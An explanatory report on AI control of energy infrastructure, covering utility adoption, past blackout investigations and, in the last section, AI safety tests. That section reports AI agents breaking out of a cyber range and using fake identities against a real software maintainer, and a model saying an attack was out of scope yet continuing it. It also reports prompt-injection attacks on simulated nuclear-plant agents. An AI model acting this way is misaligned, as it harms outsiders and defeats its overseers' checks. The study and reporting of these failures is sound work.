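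These savings are much smaller than the 40% at Yokkaichi, but the baselines differ and the processes have little in common. Yokogawa announced the savings while a detailed evaluation was still under way, so they are early results. Using less amine and steam could bring the process closer to the point where too much hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas. The safety of such a controller therefore depends on limits that it can't relax to save more.

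### What American utilities let AI do

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot et al., 2024) called the potential of AI in the industry "largely untapped". By 2026, many utilities were using it, mostly outside the control room. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers reduce their use when the grid is short of power. It also mentions running many small batteries, solar panels and similar devices as a group, known as aggregating distributed resources.

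Demand response and aggregation come closest to live control, because the software may send signals directly to equipment in homes and businesses. Utility Dive doesn't specify whether the AI sends those signals or only predicts how much power the devices can offer. A single thermostat or home battery hardly affects the grid, but a wrong signal to 100,000 batteries of 5 kilowatts each would shift 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power plant. So a utility could give AI considerable influence over the grid without connecting it to a control room.

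New York has made the most systematic attempt to find out how utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with common AI governance standards. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the companies must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

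The commission worries about invented answers, bias, wrong settings, cyberattacks and AI that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Robert Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the inquiry an audit, although the inquiry starts with the utilities' own lists rather than an inspection. Uses already known when the order came out include the following.

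| Use | Example in New York | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outages and electricity use | Several utilities | Too few repair crews or power plants ready |
| Checking trees near power lines | New York Power Authority, with images from drones | A line touches a tree that nobody cut |
| Finding room on the grid for large new customers | National Grid, with a system called GridCARE | A customer waits needlessly, or the grid has less spare capacity than planned |
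| Inspecting and mapping equipment | Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City | A faulty part stays in service |

Consolidated Edison also uses AI in customer service. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists this as a common use, along with inspections and outage modelling. None of these systems opens a breaker. They can still affect safety, since lines that sag into trees can start a cascading failure, but people have time to notice their errors. Operators can see that a demand forecast was wrong when the real demand arrives, and they can call on reserves. If an inspection misses a tree, months may pass before a hot day makes the line sag into it.

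The inventories were due in mid-November 2026, and their usefulness will depend on how much detail the companies give. The order's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so companies would have to list any system that issued live commands. But the type of model shows little about the risk. A generative model that drafts letters to customers has less power over the grid than a simple classical model that switches equipment. Regulators would learn more from a list that stated, for each system, whether a person has to act before anything physical happens.

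Arizona started a gentler inquiry in March 2026. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) invites electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI for tasks such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. It emphasises the benefits of AI and looks ahead to integrating it into the daily operation of plants and distribution systems. New York is therefore likely to collect information about risks and controls, and Arizona about opportunities.

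*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, October 2026) found AI helping utilities forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use. Business incentives may also slow adoption. In *Why can't utilities innovate?*, a podcast about new grid technology in general, Roberts (2026) remarks that every utility wants to be third in line to try something new, which leaves many technologies stuck in trials. By waiting, a utility can copy what worked elsewhere without bearing the risk of going first.

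Government money may change that. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, an AI programme of the US Energy Department, is paying for tools to manage grid operations, speed up the studies needed to connect new plants and customers, and support operators in real time. The operator support is closest to the control room, because a real-time adviser can influence a command within seconds, but it is still in development. Connection studies are an easier place to start, because engineers can check the results before anyone builds anything. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for this kind of planning.

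### Europe, China, nuclear plants and water

European transmission companies have brought AI closer to switching decisions with GridOptions and the switching software that two of them have tested, but people still make those decisions. If operators come to accept nearly every plan from such a tool, moving to supervised autonomy may look like a small step, as it did in Google's data centres, but it would remove the only check before the command.

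The review from China Southern Power Grid's research institute concerns AI that does research under human supervision. It is weak evidence of what the company lets AI do in its control rooms, since a company can be more or less cautious in its operations than in its research.

Water supply is technically closer to the Yokkaichi column than the grid is, because much of the work is keeping levels and flows near a target. Yokogawa tested its method in 2019 on a training rig with three water tanks, where the AI had to hold the level in the lowest tank steady while a device randomly disturbed the flow. A waterworks must also keep the water safe to drink, and an error in the chemistry could harm people before anyone noticed it, even with the water level on target. The New York and Arizona inquiries both include water companies, so they may show how far AI control has spread in water supply.

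The AI operators in NRT-Bench, mentioned earlier, controlled only a simulated nuclear plant. Success in controlling a distillation column is weak evidence that AI could operate a reactor, where operators have to diagnose rare emergencies.

### The Energy Department's 2024 forecast

In 2024, the US Energy Department judged that autonomous AI control of critical energy systems was unlikely in the near term. For power grids, what utilities had disclosed by late 2026 is consistent with that forecast. The department's Genesis Mission projects are too, because a tool that supports operators in real time keeps a person in charge.

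The Fadhili gas plant, a large energy facility, fits the forecast less well, because by October 2025 AI agents were directly controlling the core of one of its processes. Whether this counts against the forecast depends on what "autonomous" means. The agents ran one unit inside a conventional control system with its own safety functions, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the plant ran without staff. The case suggests that direct control will reach the energy sector through individual units of large plants well before it reaches the control room of a regional grid.

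### Why successful deployments are weak evidence

Owners try AI where a failure would do little damage. The column at Yokkaichi was hard to automate, but a mistake there would mostly have produced bad butadiene or wasted steam, and the emergency shutdown system didn't depend on the AI. Staff could also stop the AI and return to normal control, which works only while people or conventional controllers can still manage the process. That fallback isn't available to a grid in the middle of a cascading failure, because the lines are already overloaded when the operator takes over.

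The public record also leaves out failures. Suppose 20 plants try an AI controller, five give up on it, and only the successful owners issue press releases. An outsider would see 15 successes out of 15. The accounts of Yokkaichi come from the company that sells the controller, and one of the plant's staff puts the controller's reliability at 100%, which no finite record can prove. Gamble and Gao work for the companies that built and used the cooling system. They describe an automatic switch to a neutral state but don't say how often the AI triggered it, which would be more useful to a grid company than the energy savings figure.

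Savings can be a misleading sign of good control. A controller can save steam, power or money by running the process closer to a limit, which looks like an improvement until an unusual disturbance pushes the process past that limit. The earlier example of opening a line to cut costs has the same flaw. An owner who publishes the savings should also publish how close to its limits the process ran before and after the change.

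Owners may not know enough to report failures accurately. Wilden reports that one expert told Utility Dive in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits Wilden's finding that results nobody can audit are limiting the use of AI. Such a utility could see that a breaker had opened at the wrong time but could not tell whether the AI had misread the grid, received false data or pursued an aim that nobody intended. Each of these causes needs a different repair.

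Decisions are easier to reconstruct for a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which has a fixed set of sensors and two valves. Engineers can store the readings, the model version and the valve settings, then run the same model again and compare the results. An LLM agent may have read a maintenance notice, an email and the output of a simulator before it acted, and it may give a different answer when engineers repeat the request. The utility would have to save every document and tool result when the agent used it. Even then, the agent's explanation of its decision might not give the real reason.

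## What past blackouts and outages show about automated control

Companies rarely publish how their AI controllers fail, but a large blackout usually leads to an official investigation of relay records, phone transcripts and computer logs. Two very thorough investigations cover the blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal. No AI system was operating either grid, but the investigations show how control can fail without an attacker. An AI operator would have had to work with the same relays, rules and missing data.

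### No alarms in Ohio, August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the network still met the N-1 rule at 15:05, meaning it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. An hour later the cascade had begun, and FirstEnergy's operators had not known that anything was wrong for most of that hour.

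The control room's alarm software stalled at 14:14 while processing an event, and the server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure because the backup protected only against hardware faults, so the same software fault affected both servers. IT staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, although the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

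| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A line shared with the neighbouring utility AEP touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. When AEP phones, the operator reports seeing nothing |
| 15:05 | Another major line touches a tree and fails while carrying 44% of its limit. The grid now breaks the N-1 rule | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A further line hits a tree and fails at 88% of its limit | Operators notice falling voltages but not the lost lines |
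| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good at 93% of its limit | A minute later, an operator tells IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines overload, sag and fail | The shift supervisor warns a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins | Operators have not cut off any customers |

SCADA kept collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have found the lost lines by searching through their screens. They did not search because they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had happened. A nuclear plant, AEP and the regional coordinator all phoned with clues, but the operators rarely shared them with each other. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator worked across the hall from the others.

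The regional coordinator, MISO, had also lost its overview of the grid. Its state estimator had failed at 12:15 because the model still showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because the model was missing another line outage. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and MISO established that it wasn't only after phoning another coordinator. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

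The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the blackout. That is about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon and 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no equipment to disconnect that load automatically.

The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit when its relay disconnected it. A relay of this type divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance:

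*Z* = *V* / *I*

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low *Z* (voltage divided by current) usually means a fault. In the investigators' model, the voltage was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating. This put *Z* at 0.908 / 1.20, or 76% of its value at full rated load, which was low enough for the relay to react as it would to a distant short circuit. Relays on other overloaded lines reacted the same way, which made the cascade faster and wider. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

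An AI operator that read every breaker position directly from SCADA might have noticed the line failure at 15:05 within seconds. Even a simple program could have done this by comparing each reading with the one before. But developers might well give a language model only the alarm list, which is short and already in words, and such a model would have missed the failure, as the operators did. FirstEnergy's system had no warning for a failure of its alarms, so to be safe, the model would have needed regular proof that they still worked, such as a test alarm every few minutes.

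The AI would also have needed the authority to act. If it could only give advice, it would have had to persuade people to black out part of Cleveland when they saw no sign of trouble. A supervisor might reasonably have rejected that advice as an AI error.

### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for up to 16 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on the causes in March 2026.

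The problem was voltage, which depends largely on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and a shortage lowers it. Power lines produce a surplus when they carry little current. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect for this purpose.

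Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's account of the half hour before the collapse. Power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up. The swings had also caused moments of low voltage, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors.

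From 12:32:00, the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to that output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 10 when it produces 50, whatever the voltage. The plants therefore absorbed less reactive power when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage.

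At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz generating 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and others generating 928 megawatts disconnected within the next two seconds. These three losses took 21 seconds. Each one removed more equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected the next plants. Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

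Several barriers failed for different reasons:

- Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the panel, puts the share in use at 12:32 at about 58% of capacity. There was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level. This left no margin between permitted operation and disconnection.
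- Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.
- Automatic load shedding worked as its designers intended but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, not high voltage, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The parties still disagree about who was to blame, and assigning blame was not the panel's job. Before the panel reported, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its own reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to provide the voltage control the rules required. The panel found that several large conventional plants had fallen short on voltage control, but it also criticised the manual switching of reactors. According to pv magazine, it also found that operators could not see in real time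 how much reactive power the generators were failing to supply. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, which had an expert on the panel, denied any wrongdoing after the final report.

More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal. The evidence does not support the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia from spinning mass, and the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects both parts of it. In the panel's simulations, the two countries would have fallen out of step with Europe even with more inertia.

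Human operators had 78 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the last large group of plants. A fast AI operator with remote control of the reactors could have connected more of them in that time. As with falling frequency, though, the fastest part of the job doesn't need an AI operator, because a simple device that measures voltage and closes a switch could have done the same. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors.

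AI could have contributed more in the half hour before, when the operators were damping the swings. An AI operator could have simulated how those measures would affect the voltage and kept more reactors connected. But its simulation would have been too optimistic if it assumed that every plant followed the rules on disconnection. It would also have left out many small rooftop solar systems, which grid companies mostly could not monitor. Some of these switched off as the voltage rose.

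### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In both blackouts, automatic equipment made matters worse after people had lost control. In October 2025, automation by itself caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS data centres in Northern Virginia had problems for more than 14 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo among the services that people could not reach.

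The fault was in software that maintains internet addresses. Programs find an online service by looking up its name in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a planning program that regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS ran three copies of a second program to put these lists into effect, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

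Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its list was newer than the current one. That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy applied a much newer list and then began to delete outdated ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old list while it was in use, which left the directory with no address for the database. The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours.

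An AI operator could make the same mistake on a grid. An LLM agent might read the breaker positions, spend two minutes writing a switching plan and then carry it out after the grid has changed. It would need to recheck the positions immediately before each command, and the utility would need a rule for which command takes effect when two controllers issue conflicting ones.

Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system by trial and error. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because new servers did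 not yet have their network settings, and engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. AWS also disabled the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

AWS could turn off its automation because it still had a manual fallback.

### An AI coding agent at Amazon

In 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least two other disruptions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and that Amazon never published its internal report. The more serious case was a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 involving Kiro, an LLM agent that writes and runs code. According to The Decoder, the agent had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

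Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only a service that shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

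The two accounts are compatible. Wrong permissions explain how the agent could delete the system, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But finding out whether agents do so more often would require comparing the number of errors per change for people and agents.

*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. In both cases, the engineers made their changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected.

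These incidents affected software, so they are only indirect evidence about physical plant. Restoring a deleted cost report is much easier than restarting a grid. The permissions are the most relevant part, because a utility that let an LLM agent use an operator's account would give it every command the operator can send, including ones the agent never needs.

### Wrong data and incomplete goals

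Several of these cases share the same few weaknesses, and an AI operator could have all of them. One is that a system may handle missing data but not wrong data. During the October outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as planned. Its designers had set it to skip a check of customer accounts if the check returned nothing, but the check returned wrong results, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

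Wrong data can also sit in a database for a long time before it matters. In 2003, FirstEnergy believed the Sammis-Star line could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency, while AEP and the regional coordinators used a limit of 1,076. The Task Force had not established when or why the figures had diverged. An AI operator would have followed whichever number its developers loaded, and it could not have worked out which was right by reasoning about the grid. It would have found the conflict if it had compared its limits with those of neighbouring control rooms.

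Other failures came from rules that left out a safety condition. AWS's health checks removed equipment that seemed faulty, regardless of how much capacity would remain. AWS is now adding a limit on how much they can remove. In Spain, conventional plants had to match their target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. A plant could miss the target for six hours a day and still comply, but the grid collapsed in less than two minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller trained to satisfy that rule could earn a perfect score without providing any help during the collapse.

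### Conditions outside the training data

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in a situation unlike its training data. The Iberian blackout is a good test of this argument because it was the first European blackout to involve a cascade of disconnections caused by rising voltage. The load-shedding equipment in effect repeated an old response, but it contained no machine learning, so the weakness is not limited to AI.

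However, the event was partly foreseeable. The panel found that its root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and later reproduced the collapse in simulations. An AI system trained on simulated voltage problems might have learned to avoid this one, but the simulations would have needed realistic disconnection settings, and grid companies learned many of those only from the investigation.

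Human operators had no experience of such a collapse either. Sharma and Pursiainen's argument is stronger for the hours after a blackout. In Spain, attempts to restart several regions independently failed, so staff had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. Work like this involves improvising with equipment that may not respond, and the grid competitions did not include it.

### Many controllers reacting alike

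A grid can usually cope with one controller that reacts badly, but not with hundreds doing so at once. The relays in 2003 and the rooftop solar systems in 2025 each followed a reasonable rule for protecting their own equipment. Data from two solar equipment manufacturers show that rooftop systems switched off as main grid voltage rose. Each system was tiny, but together they worsened the generation shortage.

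AI could make this problem more common if many utilities bought the same model. Suppose ten utilities run ten unrelated controllers, and each has a 1% chance of reacting wrongly to a certain disturbance. The chance that all ten do so at once is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If they run ten copies of one model and receive the same signal, the chance could be close to 1%. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the identical copies tend to make them at the same time, and the combined effect could exceed the grid's reserves.

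Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models, shared data and synchronised automation can spread a failure between systems that have no physical connection. They present this as a framework, not as a finding from past cases. The October outage is a partial example. Some customers in every AWS region lost access to a data service because one of its functions depended on the Northern Virginia region, which a diagram of power lines or data centres would not have shown.

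### Power and communications

Electricity and communications depend on each other, which is why Sharma and Pursiainen call them hubs through which failures spread to other sectors. The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic lights and telecommunications. The transmission companies' phone systems kept working, but those of some power plants and local distribution companies failed, which slowed the restart. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication and data links that don't depend on public networks.

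An AI operator could tie the two sectors together more closely. The ChatGPT outage in October 2025 shows that a fault in one company's data centres can interrupt a language model used worldwide. A utility whose AI operator ran in such a data centre could lose it even when the grid was otherwise healthy. In a blackout, the data centre might be running on backup power, or the link to it might be down, so restarting the grid would require an AI that itself depended on the grid. Running the model on the utility's own premises, with its own power supply, would avoid much of this problem but would probably limit the choice of models.

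### What accident reports leave out

Large blackouts are rare, and the Task Force notes that no two are the same. Two blackouts and a few cloud outages can show that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it happens or which type is most common.

The records are incomplete even for these events. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that owners of some plants that disconnected before the Iberian blackout had no fault records, so the panel could not find out why those plants disconnected. The panel also warned that some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order, and that the published sequence may lack some disconnections. The Task Force warned that some theories about the fastest part of the 2003 cascade might never be proved.

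Hindsight makes the right action look more obvious than it was. Investigators knew that the Sammis-Star line had failed and could calculate that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand would have saved it. An operator at 15:45 would have had to cut power to a large part of two cities without knowing whether the blackout would happen anyway. Claims that AI would have prevented these events also benefit from hindsight, including the suggestions above about reading breaker positions or simulating the voltage. Nobody has tested them on the data that operators had at the time.

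Accident reports mostly leave out the failures that automation stopped, because a disturbance that automatic equipment contains rarely gets a long report. This is their most important omission, and it biases them in the opposite direction from company announcements. The 2003 investigation found that most of New England kept its power after separating from the rest of the grid, partly because automatic equipment there quickly cut off enough customers to balance supply and demand. Grids also routinely survive the sudden loss of large generators without a blackout. Since nobody counts the disasters avoided, accident reports can't show whether automation has caused more blackouts than it has prevented.

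## Tests of AI operators that are deceived or act against instructions

None of these accidents involved an AI system running physical infrastructure, so the evidence on deception and misalignment, two of the four routes to harm, comes mostly from experiments. One experiment tests deception directly, in a simulated nuclear control room. The most detailed tests of misalignment involve hacking and programming, so applying their results to a control room takes more guesswork.

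### A simulated nuclear plant under attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tests five LLM agents that run a simulated nuclear plant while hostile messages arrive from outside. One agent has final command, two control the reactor and the turbine, one does minor field work, and a safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. The same language model plays all five roles.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. A session counts as a failure as soon as the plant loses any of them. This measure is more objective than those in many similar tests, where another language model judges whether a reply looks harmful.

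In every session, ordinary software also blocks some of the agents' actions, such as bypassing a safety system, and sends other high-impact actions to a simulated human supervisor for approval.

In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 13 sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 35B in 17 each, and Gemma 4 26B in 18. The failure rates ranged from 8.7% to 12.1%.

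Replaying fixed attacks makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker would adapt to the replies. When the attacking software wrote new messages for each model, GPT-5.4 mini failed in 23.7% of 574 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%, although Haiku had done better than GPT-5.4 mini in the replay. Adaptation may not explain the whole difference between these failure rates and the lower ones in the replay, because Lee and colleagues had filtered the recorded attacks before replaying them. Even so, the replay rates aren't an upper limit on how often the models fail.

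The plant is a text-based simulation with 14 continuous variables, so the test is better evidence about teamwork and judgement than about reactor physics. The simulated supervisor follows fixed rules, whereas a real one might notice something odd or, at the end of a long shift, approve a request without reading it. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026. No human crew faced the same messages, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

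### Defences that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional guardrails, such as a rule that a second agent must agree to a high-impact action. With all ten on, GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. With about 290 sessions in each group, a rise that small could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the guardrails had no measurable effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

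The safety adviser's effect varied much more. The table gives failure rates with and without the adviser. Each rate is based on 72 sessions, excluding a few simulator errors.

| Plant at the start | Guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal | All ten | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Small coolant leak | None | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
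| Small coolant leak | All ten | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the adviser almost eliminated GPT-5.4 mini's failures but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often. In their logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests that the one running on GPT-5.4 mini rejected, which may explain the difference. But Claude Haiku 4.5's increase from 24 failures to 31 could be chance, and the model did better with the adviser in the other three rows. Averaged over all four rows, the adviser lowered each model's failure rate by about three percentage points.

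It is therefore uncertain whether any of these defences made Claude Haiku 4.5 less safe. There is better evidence that a defence can work well for one model in one situation and fail in another. This is another reason for a utility to retest the whole system whenever it changes the model.

### Whether different models fail together

Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap. If so, a utility could use different models to check one another. But models that failed independently would produce almost the same result. If each of four models fails in 10% of sessions, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one fails is

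1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.34

If the models failed independently, a rough estimate is that attacks would defeat at least one model in 34% of sessions, or about 51 of 149. Using the models' actual failure rates raises the prediction to 55. The total would have been 65 (17 + 13 + 18 + 17) if no attack had defeated more than one model, and 18 with the greatest possible overlap. The observed total was 50, which is close to the prediction for independent failures but indicates slightly more overlap.

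The published counts of unique and shared failures allow a more detailed comparison.

| Models that the attack defeated | Sessions expected if failures are independent | Sessions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 |
| One | 46 | 37 |
| Two | 8 | 11 |
| Three | 0.7 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0 |

More attacks defeated two or three models than would be expected if the models failed independently, though 149 sessions are too few to rule out chance. The zero in the last row means very little, because independent models would all fail together only about once in 7,300 sessions.

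Different models would still be useful as checks on one another if they failed independently. Two models that each failed in 10% of sessions would then both fail in only 1%. In the replay, a single model failed in about 11% of sessions and both models in an average pair failed in 1.9%, so checking with a second model could have prevented most of the failures.

That estimate is optimistic because nobody ran the models as a panel. It assumes that if one model kept its own plant safe, it would also have rejected the other model's harmful action, but the first model may never have had to judge that action. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate that a panel of all four would have blocked every attack, and they call the result an upper bound. An attacker who knew about the panel could look for messages that misled every member. The models might also all receive the same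 falsified measurements.

A panel that must agree unanimously will also block some actions that the plant needs. If each of four models independently rejects 5% of necessary actions, the panel rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That may be acceptable for an action that can wait. In Ohio in 2003, cutting off a large number of customers could have prevented the blackout, and a panel that delayed this would have had the same result as the operators who did nothing.

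### The British incident of July 2026

A misaligned agent can cause harm without anyone deceiving it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents solved hacking challenges in cyber ranges, which imitate real networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

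In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, an error in the task description also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke out of the exercise in some runs with correct instructions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting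 incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

### What the agent would say if asked

One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the task from just before the attack, this time in a simulation without internet access, and edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to include facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

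When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack. It did so in all 25 runs with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Missing information therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, but didn't have the training data to check.

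This result weakens two safeguards for an AI operator. A utility might question the agent about hypothetical emergencies before giving it any authority, but Mythos 5 answered correctly and then acted against its answers. The utility might also have a person or another AI read the agent's reasoning, which works less well if the reasoning contains a plausible but false justification. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

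A second experiment placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. The last column gives the main explanation in each model's reasoning for the attacks it did not complete.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
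| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way to carry it out, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Even for Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 1% by the formula for clean records. That limit could be higher because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios.

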